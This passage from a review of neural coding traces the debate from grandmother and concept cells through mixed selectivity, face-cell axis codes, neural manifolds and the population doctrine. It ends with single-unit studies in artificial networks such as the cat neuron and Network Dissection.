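| Meaning of "grandmother cell" | What would count against it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The only cell for one thing | Two cells for the same thing | About 4% of pictures excited at least two of the few dozen units recorded together |
| One of many cells, each of which responds to one thing | A neuron that responds to two things | Two single neurons in the 2005 experiment did |
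| One of many cells, each of which represents one thing but may respond to others | Proof that the brain uses the responses to the other things | Recordings alone cannot provide it |

The version of the grandmother cell hypothesis with one cell per thing was never plausible. If a billion neurons included exactly one for Jennifer Aniston and one for each of the other things shown on the screen, the chance of finding even one of them in the whole 2005 study would have been about one in 10,000. The intermediate version is the easiest to test, and the data are weak evidence against it.

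The last row is closest to what Bowers defends. In models of reading with one unit per word, the unit for "dog" becomes slightly active when the word is "dot", although it does not stand for "dot". Similarly, a cell for a grandmother might fire weakly in response to her sister. A theory can reasonably allow this, but then a second response no longer refutes it. This also makes the theory more like distributed coding, in which a unit also responds to several related things. The two theories still differ in how other cells use the activity.

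### What the cells might be for

None of these studies silenced a concept cell to see what the patient could no longer do. *Grandmother cells* describes three ways such a cell could be wired. A "dead-end" cell fires for a grandmother but sends nothing to the cells that control behaviour. A "bottleneck" cell carries nearly all the information about her, so losing a few such cells would make her unrecognizable. An "integrated" cell sends its output alongside that of many broadly tuned neurons, whose output is sufficient without it. The article presents integrated cells as the most likely.

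Its main evidence comes from 219 neurons that a researcher had recorded in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex while the animal distinguished trees from other things. A Kohonen network used the recordings to tell which category the monkey had seen and was right 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 selective neurons made no significant difference, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both categories and preferred one made the network much less accurate. However, none of the selective neurons responded to every tree, so each was a poor detector of the category. Concept cells respond to nearly all the pictures of a particular person, so leaving them out of a similar analysis might reduce accuracy more.

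Damage to the human MTL provides more direct evidence. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that people who have lost parts of it on both sides generally still perceive pictures normally, so the MTL can't be where perception happens. The cells also start responding about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is rather late for perception. Concept cells match Barlow's description of sparse, meaningful neurons, but his doctrine was about perception, and concept cells are in a region that people need for remembering.

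Other experiments support a role for concept cells in memory. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (2015), Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried recorded from a hippocampal neuron that fired at 13.1 spikes per second to a picture of the patient's relative and at 3.6, about its baseline rate, to the Eiffel Tower. After the patient had seen a single composite picture of the relative at the Eiffel Tower, the response to the tower alone rose to 7.6, though the neuron still responded more strongly to the relative. If cells regularly acquire associations this way, a cell that responds to two things may be encoding a connection between them rather than two unrelated meanings.

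Concept cells also respond when the person or thing they are selective for is not on the screen. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* reports that cells selective for a noun fired again when the patient read a pronoun that referred to it, such as "she". The word "she" could refer to any woman, so the response must have depended on the preceding text.

Written names provide a stricter test of whether a cell represents a concept. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 (27%) also responded to the matching written name, and the researchers reserved the term "concept cells" for them. The other 228 could be selective for something visual in the picture. A looser definition would therefore yield more concept cells from the same data.

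### The same person in different stories

A memory usually combines a person with a place, a time and an event. In rats and monkeys, many hippocampal neurons change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. If human concept cells did the same, a "Jackie Chan" cell might respond to Jackie Chan only in one situation.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this with short stories in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. They recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. In most sessions they chose two people, at least one of whom had excited a unit during screening, and placed each in two stories. In one story, the patient visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into Jackie Chan. The patients learned the four stories, then retold each one when they saw a picture representing its opening cue, such as the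 time of year.

While the patients were learning, 33 units responded differently to the two people (or, in five cases, to two places). Only one of the 33 also distinguished between the two stories about its preferred person or place. The researchers could analyse 22 of these units during retelling. Sixteen distinguished the people or places, often beginning to fire before the patient said the name, but none distinguished the stories.

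A failure to find a difference can mean that a test is too weak, so Rey and colleagues also used equivalence tests, which check whether two responses are close enough to count as the same. At least 95% of the comparisons without a significant difference passed. They then trained a decoder on all the units in each session, including the unresponsive ones. It identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, when chance was 50%. When the decoder had to choose among all four stories, it was right 39% of the time. A decoder that picked the right person 84% of the time and then guessed the story would score 42%, so the units seem to have provided no information about the story.

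During learning, the same photograph of a person appeared in both stories, which could have made the responses look more alike than they would in everyday life. But the result also held when the patients retold the stories without seeing the photograph. All the people and places were familiar to the patients, so the experiment doesn't show how neurons respond to someone a patient has just met.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, looked for neurons that represent the context itself. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", followed by two of four pictures. The patient then chose the picture that best answered the question. Because the question came first, the researchers could measure its effect on neurons while the patient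 looked at the pictures.

The picture affected the firing of 597 neurons, and the question affected 200. One neuron fired whenever a biscuit appeared, whatever the question. Another fired for every picture after the question "Older?". Only 50 neurons responded to a particular combination, such as a picture of a train after the question about which image was brighter. The researchers had chosen the four pictures because they excited neurons in an earlier screening, so 597 is not an estimate of how common such neurons are. They had not selected the questions this way.

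Bausch and colleagues describe the picture neurons and question neurons as largely separate groups, since the question did not affect 524 of the 597 picture neurons. But the other 73 were in both groups, compared with about 38 expected if the two properties were independent. Neurons sensitive to the picture were therefore more likely to be sensitive to the question. Some of the neurons in both groups show mixed selectivity, which is much more prominent in other parts of the brain.

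The study found many context neurons, whereas Rey and colleagues found almost no sign of context. The difference may be due to the task. A question such as "Bigger?" determines what the patient has to do with each picture, but a change of setting, such as a waterfall, doesn't change who Jackie Chan is. Both studies found that most neurons that respond to a person or thing continue to do so when the context changes.

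Separate neurons for content and context can still form a joint memory if they fire together. Bausch and colleagues found that picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before question neurons in the hippocampus. This pattern was absent before the experiment, appeared during it and persisted afterwards, as one would expect if the task had strengthened connections between the neurons. The evidence comes from only 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and the effect was significant in three of the six sessions. If the result holds up, a memory such as "the biscuit, when I was judging age" is a combination of active cells, each with its own meaning, similar to what Barlow proposed for percepts.

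### Single concepts or regions of meaning

Most of the experiments so far treated a response as either present or absent. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* points out that the choice of pictures encouraged this. To excite as many units as possible, researchers had usually shown very mixed sets, with pictures of, for example, an actress, a bridge, a spider and a hamburger. Such sets seldom contain two things that are close in meaning. With pictures from narrow categories such as insects or clothes, the study found units that responded more strongly to some members of a category than to others.

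This changes how to interpret the estimate that a cell responds to about 15 things out of 10,000. If the 15 are unrelated, the cell's firing is ambiguous without looking at other cells. If they are closely related, such as actors in the same kind of comedy, the cell has one fairly broad meaning. In either case, a mixed set of 94 pictures will usually include only one of the 15, so the cell will look like a detector for a single thing.

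Karkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, designed an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. Their system analysed a neuron's spikes while the patient was still looking at pictures. When a picture evoked a response, the system selected new pictures based on how similar they were to it in meaning. Concept cells had graded responses that weakened as pictures became less similar in meaning to the preferred one, much as a cell in the motor cortex fires less as a movement turns away from its preferred direction. The responses fell off most steeply in the hippocampus. The work is a preprint, but its method directly addresses the weakness of mixed picture sets.

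Models that place each concept at a point in a continuous space of meanings fitted the population's activity better than models that sort concepts into categories or link them in a network. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, had already found signs of such organization. They recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the activity evoked by some members of a category could recognize the category from the activity evoked by other members. It could not have done so if each concept had its own set of cells, with no overlap between related concepts.

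Films are a harder test because people, places and events change together. Gerken, Darcher and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, trained decoders on the activity of MTL neurons recorded while patients watched a film. Neurons that do not count as responsive by the usual criteria contributed much of the decoding performance. A threshold of five standard deviations selects cells with strong, clear responses, but a decoder can also get useful information by combining many weaker responses. As with the face cells that Rolls studied, the brain may not combine them this way.

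These results count against all-or-none concept cells, but they do not show that each neuron measures an axis of meaning. As an invented example, suppose bread, cake and pure sugar lie in that order along an axis of sweetness. A neuron tuned to cake might fire at 2, 12 and 2 spikes per second to the three foods, while a neuron that measures sweetness might fire at 2, 7 and 12. Both have graded responses, and a test with only bread and cake could not tell them apart. The tuning curves that Karkowski and colleagues describe have a width around a preferred meaning, which fits the neuron tuned to cake. The current evidence therefore favours cells that each cover a small region of meaning. A weighted sum of many such cells could still measure sweetness, so the population can contain axes of meaning even if no single neuron follows one.

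The rest of the brain may use a different code. The review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026) describes concept cells as building blocks for memories of particular events and contrasts them with the more distributed representations that the neocortex uses for general knowledge.

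## Mixed selectivity, axis codes and neural manifolds, 2012 to 2026

In most of the experiments so far, researchers recorded between one and a few dozen cells at a time. Electrode arrays, and microscopes that film the glow of active cells, have since let them record many more. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, lists recordings of hundreds of neurons in an isolated retina, thousands in the visual cortex of mice and tens of thousands across the brain of a baby zebrafish. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, say that better recording techniques moved mainstream analysis from single neurons to populations.

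Recording cells simultaneously reveals the noise they share and how their joint activity changes during a single trial. It also brings many cells with no obvious preference into the data, because an array picks up whatever cells lie near it.

### Cells that respond to combinations

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in memory, attention and decisions, respond to combinations of circumstances. One cell might fire for a certain picture only during one of two tasks. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Such cells are hard to label, and for a long time researchers rarely analysed them, although they often saw them.

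A small example shows how they could be useful. Suppose an animal has to keep track of two things, a and b, each of which can be on or off. It has one cell for each. A receiving cell adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a cut-off. The two things can combine in four ways, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for when to fire. With the two pure cells as inputs, the receiving cell can implement 14 of them.

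| Rule for firing | Number of such rules | Two pure cells | With a third cell for "a and b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, or never | 2 | possible | possible |
| In exactly one situation | 4 | possible | possible |
| In all situations but one | 4 | possible | possible |
| Depending on a alone or b alone | 4 | possible | possible |
| When a and b differ, or when they match | 2 | impossible | possible |

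The third cell fires only when a and b are both on, so its activity is the product ab. The sum a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one of a and b is on and 0 otherwise, so a receiving cell with a cut-off of 0.5 fires when a and b differ. Reversing the signs makes it fire when they match. The third cell helps only if it mixes a and b non-linearly. A cell that fired in proportion to a + b would not help, because the receiving cell can already compute that sum.

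In geometric terms, the two pure cells place the four situations at the corners of a square, and the third cell lifts one corner out of the plane. The information theorist Thomas Cover published the general rule in 1965. If p points lie in d dimensions without accidental alignments, the number of ways in which a weighted sum with a cut-off can divide them is

2 × [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, d)],

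where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Four points give 14 in two dimensions and 16 in three. With 24 points there are about 16.8 million possible divisions. A weighted sum can produce only 0.5% of them in five dimensions, but half of them in eleven and all of them in 23.

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from monkeys doing a memory task. The monkeys saw two of four pictures, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. In one version of the task they then judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in the other they picked out the two pictures in order. With 12 possible sequences and two versions, the task had 24 situations.

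To test whether the information depended on specialized cells, Rigotti and colleagues altered the recorded responses so that no cell's average activity differed between, for example, the two versions of the task. A decoder using the whole population could still identify which version the monkey was doing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this test as excluding the selective neurons, but Rigotti's group kept the cells and removed only their selectivity.

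Information about the task can survive in how cells fire together, even when no single cell's average activity reveals it. Suppose cell X fires for picture 1 in the first task and for picture 2 in the second, while cell Y fires for picture 1 in both. Neither cell's average differs between the tasks. But X and Y are both active or both silent in the first task, while only one of them is active at a time in the second. A receiving cell would need an intermediate step to extract this information, as with the earlier pair of on/off units that agree or disagree.

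Rigotti and colleagues also estimated the dimensionality of the activity from the number of yes/no rules that a linear decoder could learn. It was close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly, and collapsed when they made errors because there was less non-linear mixing. The monkeys had not simply forgotten the pictures, since a decoder could still identify them on error trials.

A lapse of attention could reduce the mixing and independently cause the error, but an experiment in mice makes this less likely. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a task in which the correct turn, left or right, depended on whether a later cue matched an earlier one. This is the same kind of rule that two pure cells cannot support. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, cells carried 86% less information about the combination of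 the two cues on error trials. The mice's errors were scattered among correct trials, and error trials took about as long as correct ones, so the mice seemed engaged in the task. Nobody in either experiment restored the mixing to see whether performance recovered.

*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* mentions another proposed advantage: a population can carry several variables, and other cells can read one of them with little interference from the rest. But more dimensions can also make it harder to generalize across contexts. With only the pure cells, switching a on changes the activity by (1, 0), whether or not b is on. A receiving cell that learns to detect a while b is off can therefore also detect it when b is on. With the third cell, the change is (1, 0, 0) when b is off and (1, 0, 1) when b is on. These two directions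 are 45° apart, so what the receiving cell learned in one context transfers less well to the other.

Researchers measure this with a parallelism score, which is high when the arrows point the same way. Chung and Abbott cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus in which the score indicated representations that transfer between contexts while keeping information about other variables. The prefrontal cortex thus seems to mix its variables only partly. The amount of mixing also depends on the region. In the medial temporal lobe, Bausch and colleagues found few cells that responded to combinations of variables.

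### Face cells as axes

A cell with mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex often has no short description. Face cells in the inferior temporal cortex do seem to have one, but not the one many physiologists expected. In 2010, Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao reported on cells in the anterior medial face patch (AM), the last stage of face processing in this part of the monkey's brain. They found that some responded to only a few individuals, whichever way the head was turned, so these looked like cells for particular people.

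Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, tested this interpretation with a mathematical description of faces. On each of 200 photographs, they marked 58 points, such as those outlining the eyes and mouth, whose positions described the face's shape. They then warped each photograph until its points matched the average positions, and called what remained, such as skin tone and texture, the face's appearance. They summarized shape and appearance in 25 numbers each, so every face became a point in a 50-dimensional face space.

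From this space, they generated 2,000 artificial faces and showed them to two monkeys for 150 milliseconds at a time. They recorded from 205 cells, 99 in AM and 106 in two patches at an earlier stage. The responses approximately followed a formula that *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes as

r = c · f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of numbers that describes the face, c is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. Cells in the earlier patches mostly had axes for shape, and cells in AM mostly had axes for appearance.

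In an invented two-dimensional example where c is (0.6, 0.8), the faces (3, 4) and (7, 1) both give c · f = 5. The cell responds equally to both, though they are as far from each other as the first is from the average face at (0, 0). Any change perpendicular to the axis leaves the response the same. In Caltech's *Cracking the Code of Facial Recognition*, Tsao describes each cell as having a 49-dimensional "null space" of such changes.

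A cell for a particular person should behave differently. It should respond most to that person's face and less to any face further away, whatever the direction. Chang and Tsao called this the exemplar model and compared it with the axis model in several ways:

- They measured how AM cells' responses varied perpendicular to the preferred axis. The curves were nearly flat, whereas simulated exemplar cells produced clear humps.
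- They calculated a cell's axis during the recording, generated new faces that varied along it or perpendicular to it, and showed them to the same cell. Across 22 cells, the responses changed strongly along the axis and hardly at all in the perpendicular direction.
- They fitted both models to responses to 1,900 faces and predicted the responses to another 100. In 32 cells, the axis model explained 57% of the variance on average and the exemplar model 42%. Noise in the responses limited any model to about 71%.

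Each response is roughly a weighted sum of a face's features, so a weighted sum of the responses should recover the features. Chang and Tsao fitted the weights on 1,999 faces and used those weights to reconstruct the one face they had left out. With all 205 cells, the reconstruction was closer to the correct face than to any other in a set of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing. Human volunteers also matched the reconstructions to the real faces more often than to similar distractors.

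The axis model gives a new explanation of the apparent identity cells. Some AM cells barely respond until a face is far along their axis, and then respond strongly. If positions along the axis follow a bell curve and a cell responds strongly only to faces more than two standard deviations above the average, about 2 faces in 100 will excite it. Tested with a small set of photographs, it will look like a cell for one or two people. The model also explains why even very selective AM cells sometimes respond to several faces that do not look alike. Those faces have similar positions on the cell's axis but differ in the other 49 dimensions.

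This result only partly supports Barlow. An experimenter can still state and test what a single cell means without looking at other cells, but the cell measures only a face's position along its preferred axis, and it takes many cells to specify a face. The preferred axis is a direction in the space of faces, whereas the directions described earlier are in the space of neural activity. The two are related because, if every cell responds linearly, each feature of a face also corresponds to a direction in the population's activity.

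In a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected the claim that the paper had "cracked the code" of face recognition. They noted that researchers had long proposed population coding for faces, and called the idea of one neuron per face a straw man. They were right about such grandmother cells, which Rolls had argued against for decades. But the exemplar model is a more serious rival, because an exemplar cell can respond to many faces similar to the one that excites it most. Freiwald and Tsao's cells had seemed to support that model.

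According to Scientific American's *How We Save Face*, Quian Quiroga accepted that neurons in the face patches encode features rather than particular people. This does not contradict his work on concept cells, which are in a different region and mostly respond to people the patient knows. The 2017 experiment used unfamiliar faces. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* extended the test to familiar faces. In face patch AM, a cell's axis for familiar faces differed from its axis for unfamiliar ones, but only late in the response.

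A cell's axis can also depend on the kind of picture. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* compared the axes of face cells for faces and for other objects. The two axes matched at first, but about 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the axis for faces switched, leaving them uncorrelated. A cell's label is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of picture and the time since it appeared. Axes may nonetheless be common in vision. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that neurons in V4, an earlier visual area, respond in a graded way between the images that excite them least and most. It is unknown whether these cells share a small set of axes.

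### How to find a manifold

Chang and Tsao started with a space of stimuli and asked where each cell fits in it. Many researchers begin with the activity itself and look for the few directions along which it mostly varies. The usual method is principal component analysis. The researcher subtracts each unit's average activity, then calculates the covariance of every pair of units, which is the average product of their deviations. If C is the table of all these covariances, the principal components are the directions w, of length 1, for which

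C w = λw.

Here λ is the variance of the activity along w, and the first component is the one with the largest λ.

In the earlier example of two faces at three levels of contrast, each unit has a variance of 91.7, and their covariance is 41.7. The first component points along (1, 1) and has a variance of 133.3. The second points along (1, −1) and has a variance of 50. A researcher who keeps only the first component retains 73% of the variance, all of it from contrast, but loses the difference between A and B, which distinguished the faces. Variance measures how much a population's activity changes along a direction, which may have little to do with how much the change matters to the animal.

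When a few components account for most of the variance, the activity stays near a flat surface with few dimensions. Researchers call this surface a neural manifold, although Chung and Abbott note that noisy activity rarely forms a manifold in the strict mathematical sense.

The surface can also be curved. Some neurons fire depending on which direction an animal's head is pointing. As the head turns through a full circle, the activity of the population travels around a loop. One number gives the position on the loop, but the loop occupies at least two dimensions and possibly many. Humphries calls the first count the intrinsic dimension and the second the embedding dimension. Principal component analysis measures only the embedding dimension, so it can overestimate how many numbers the activity depends on, though other methods can find the loop itself. The same problem arises for curved features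 in language models.

### Rotations in the motor cortex

The population vector assumed that each cell in the motor cortex has a preferred direction of movement. But the firing of many of these cells rises and falls in complicated ways during a single reach, which a fixed preference doesn't explain. In 2012, Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues instead studied how the state of the whole population changes from one moment to the next. They reduced the activity of monkeys' motor and premotor cortex to its first few principal components, then searched for planes in which it rotates. If x and y are the coordinates in such a plane, a pure rotation follows

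dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx,

where ω is the speed of rotation. The current state then determines the next one.

The activity turned through part of a circle during a reach, even though a reach does not repeat as a rhythmic movement such as walking does. It turned the same way for different reaches but started from different states, which the brain had set up before the arm moved. On this account, the motor cortex generates patterns that can drive the muscles, and a cell's apparent preference for one direction is a by-product of its part in the pattern.

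Rotation alone is weak evidence that an area generates its own activity. If one cell's firing follows cos ωt and another's follows the same curve a quarter of a cycle later, a plot of one against the other is a circle. Cells that peak one after another therefore tend to produce rotations even if the sequence originates outside the area.

Chung and Abbott describe a more specific test. In a system that generates its own activity, the same state must always lead to the same next state, so its path can't cross itself. Researchers use the term "tangling" for how often a population comes close to breaking this rule. While monkeys performed a cycling movement, tangling was much lower in the primary motor cortex than in the primary sensory cortex or the muscles. In the supplementary motor area, which helps organize sequences, the activity followed a spiral, so each cycle of the movement had its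 own place on the path. We would expect low tangling in an area that generates its own activity, but an area could also inherit it from untangled inputs.

### Learning inside and outside the manifold

All of these studies analysed activity that the animals were already producing. *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the manifold limits the activity an animal can learn to produce. The experimenters used a brain-computer interface, which moves a cursor according to a formula they choose. They therefore knew exactly how each unit affected the cursor, which nobody knows for the movement of an arm.

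If two units, A and B, always rise and fall together, their activity stays on the line A = B. When the cursor's speed depends on A + B, experimenters can reverse the formula and stay within the manifold, and the animal only has to use its existing patterns in a new way. Making the speed depend on A − B is a change outside the manifold, so the cursor won't move until the animal learns to activate one unit without the other.

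Sadtler and colleagues did this with 85 to 91 units in the primary motor cortex of two monkeys, who moved the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. Each unit was all the spikes detected by one electrode, so some units combined several neurons. At the start of each day, they estimated a ten-dimensional manifold with factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but sets aside variation unique to each unit. They first gave the monkey a formula that worked well, then replaced it with one that changed the mapping either within the manifold or outside it.

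The monkeys regained much of their skill in the 42 sessions with a change within the manifold, but their performance stayed poor in the 54 sessions with a change outside it. When the group restored the original formula, the monkeys were briefly clumsy after the first kind of change but not after the second, which is further evidence that they had adapted only to the first. The group made sure that the two kinds of change were equally disruptive at the start and required similar changes in the preferred directions of individual units, so neither factor can explain the difference in learning.

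This is the best evidence so far that a manifold is more than a convenient summary, because it predicted what the animals could learn. Sadtler and colleagues suggested that shared patterns of activity might be more basic units of voluntary control than individual neurons. The figure of ten dimensions is less certain, because their daily estimates of the best number ranged from 4 to 16. They declined to say what the motor cortex's "true" dimensionality is, which probably depends on the behaviour and the animal's skill.

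The experiment tested learning over hours. In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues reported that monkeys could learn mappings outside the manifold over several days of practice, and that new activity patterns appeared during learning. The manifold is thus a limit on fast learning rather than a permanent one. The limit also need not come from the wiring of the motor cortex. If a monkey solves a new mapping by reusing its existing commands, for example by aiming left to make the cursor go up, it can produce only the patterns those commands evoke.

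Oby's group then tested the path that activity takes through the manifold. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), they rewarded monkeys for changing the natural order of their neural activity, in some cases by reversing it. The monkeys could not do so. One would expect this if the current state largely determines the next, as in Churchland's account, and it is much harder to explain as an artefact of how researchers plotted the data.

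### The population doctrine

Some neuroscientists concluded from such work that the population should take the place that Barlow had given to the single neuron. Yuste had argued in 2015 that networks of neurons can have properties that none of their cells has, and may be the brain's functional units. Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham took up the theme in *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), presenting the population as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden applied the doctrine to cognition in 2021, and organized it around five concepts:

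- The state space is the space of activity introduced earlier, with one axis for each neuron.
- The manifold is the part of that space in which the activity stays.
- A coding dimension is a direction along which activity changes with something of interest, such as the value of a reward.
- A subspace is a set of directions that the brain can use for one purpose while it uses others for something else. If muscles respond only to A + B, for instance, the cortex can prepare a movement by raising A and lowering B, and the arm will stay still.
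- Dynamics are the rules by which one state leads to the next.

A supporter of Barlow could use all five concepts to describe many neurons at once. Whether they replace his doctrine depends on how strong a claim one makes for them. Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing the number of dimensions helps make sense of complicated data, from a strong principle, that it reveals the signal the brain actually works with. Under the strong principle, the brain runs a low-dimensional system on many neurons because individual neurons are fragile and their synapses are unreliable.

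Suppose a neuron fires just before a mouse turns left. Barlow would say that it signals a left turn. In the most extreme version of the strong principle, the neuron contributes a lot to the population's path for "left" but isn't tuned to anything. Both accounts predict the same recordings from that neuron. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to silence the neuron and adjust others so that the population's path stayed the same. If the mouse still turned left, the path would be the better explanation.

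Nobody can yet adjust a whole population so precisely, but coarser experiments support a similar conclusion. Hu and colleagues describe one in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one hemisphere, the activity there was disrupted but soon returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced both hemispheres, it did not recover before the delay ended. The pattern can therefore survive an interruption in many of the cells that carry it, provided the other hemisphere can restore it. This favours a population-level explanation, though one in which the population has two connected parts rather than being a single uniform pool.

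Decoding alone supports neither principle. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which a picture's category could be decoded from many brain areas, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it. They recommend treating the choice of unit, whether neuron, population or something else, as a hypothesis to test, because finding structure at one level doesn't rule out a better explanation at another.

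### Counting dimensions

The strong principle predicts that activity has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Simple tasks can make this appear true of any brain. If a monkey reaches for eight targets and a researcher averages each neuron's activity over the reaches to each target, the result is eight points, which span at most seven dimensions however many neurons were recorded. Following the activity over time adds more points, but they are closely related. A population capable of hundreds of patterns may therefore show only a handful in such an experiment.

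Humphries lists other choices that change the result. Most anaesthetics make neurons switch on and off together, which lowers the number of dimensions. So does counting spikes over longer intervals, as Humphries found with 95 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*. The number also depends on whether a researcher wants to account for 80% or 90% of the variance.

Richer recordings gave much higher estimates of dimensionality. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice that were moving spontaneously. They needed 128 dimensions to account for about 86% of the variance that the neurons reliably shared, and described the activity as high-dimensional. Humphries replies that 128 is only about 1% of the possible number, so one could equally call the activity low-dimensional. The method was also linear, so if the activity lies on a curved manifold,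 it would have fewer intrinsic dimensions than the method counted.

In a second study that year, Stringer's group showed mice 2,800 natural images. The variance in neural activity along the nth principal component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so there was no point after which the remaining components were negligible. If the rule held exactly for 2,800 components, the first 10 would account for 34% of the variance, the first 100 for 61% and the first 1,000 for 88%. The group proved that if the variance fell off more slowly than this, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in activity. The visual cortex seems to use nearly as many dimensions as it can while still responding similarly to similar images, which is hard to reconcile with a small, flat manifold, at least in that area.

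The words "high" and "low" also mean different things in different studies. Rigotti and colleagues called prefrontal activity high-dimensional because its dimensionality was close to the maximum possible for 24 situations. Sadtler and colleagues called ten dimensions low because they recorded about 90 units. Humphries cites an estimate of about 100 dimensions for the inferior temporal cortex, extrapolated from the responses of 674 neurons to 806 pictures. That is large compared with the dimensionality in either of the other studies, but tiny compared with the number of neurons in the area. Findings of mixed selectivity and of low-dimensional manifolds can therefore both be correct, even for the same cells.

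Humphries concludes that the brain probably uses both principles. The head-direction system, where one number describes the population's activity, fits the strong principle well. In other areas, reducing the dimensions may remove something important. Some neurons, known as soloists, fire largely independently of the rest, so they contribute little to an analysis of shared patterns. Modelling work that Humphries cites suggests that in the visual cortex, these neurons respond most consistently to a given stimulus.

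## Single units in artificial networks, 2012 to 2021

### The cat neuron

Researchers on artificial networks began to focus on single units at about the time many neuroscientists were moving away from them. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) cites as its inspiration the conjecture that the human brain contains highly specific "grandmother neurons". The group, from Stanford and Google, wanted to know whether a unit could become selective for faces from unlabelled images. If so, a baby might in principle learn to group faces just from seeing many of them.

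They trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million still frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. As in Olshausen and Field's model, training minimized a reconstruction error plus a penalty for activity, but here the penalty applied to the pooled activity of groups of units. This encouraged similar features to form in the same group, so the pooled response would change little when the image changed slightly.

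The group measured selectivity for cats by showing the trained network 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each unit, they placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, labeled a picture as a cat if the unit's activation exceeded the threshold, and kept the threshold that labeled the most pictures correctly. They tested selectivity for human faces in the same way with 37,000 images.

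| Correct answers | Human faces | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering no | 65% | 65% |
| Best unit before training | 67% | 66% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74% | 68% |
| Best unit after training | 82% | 75% |

The best unit for cat faces, often called the cat neuron, was a real but modest detector. It made about 7,200 mistakes, whereas always answering no would have produced 10,000. The group chose the unit and its threshold on the same pictures used to score it, which inflates the result. The inflation must be small, because the same procedure gained almost nothing in the untrained network. When the group removed images with human faces from the training set, the best face unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so its selectivity depended on training with faces.

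The experiment showed that selectivity for a category can emerge without labels. A unit that responds to cat faces in general is closer to Konorski's gnostic units than to a cell that responds to one grandmother. Le and colleagues did not test how removing the unit would affect the network.

### Units against random directions

The cat neuron did better than image templates, but the group had not compared it with other directions in the same layer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made this comparison in other networks. They picked out the images that most excited single units, then the images furthest along random directions, which combine all of a layer's units with random weights.

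Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in the space of a network's activity. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most excited one unit shared a round lower stroke, while the images furthest along one random direction had either a straight upper stroke or a round lower one. In AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, random directions also seemed as coherent as units. The team concluded that meaning lies in the space of activity as a whole rather than in individual units.

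The evidence was thin for such a broad claim. The researchers judged by eye whether a few images had something in common, and did not count how often units and random directions passed this check. Almost any direction might pass with digits, because the test set has about 1,000 examples of each digit and the few images furthest along a direction are likely to show only one or two different digits. They also acknowledged that this kind of analysis does not explain a network's behaviour on other images.

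Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They assembled images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the places in the images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and measured how well these places matched each concept:

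IoU = (area in both the active region and the concept) / (area in at least one of them).

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This is a low bar. If the active region and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because 8/192 is about 0.042. But a unit can't score high on a concept much larger than its active region. If the concept covers ten times the area, the score is at most 0.1, even when the active region lies entirely inside the concept. Changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

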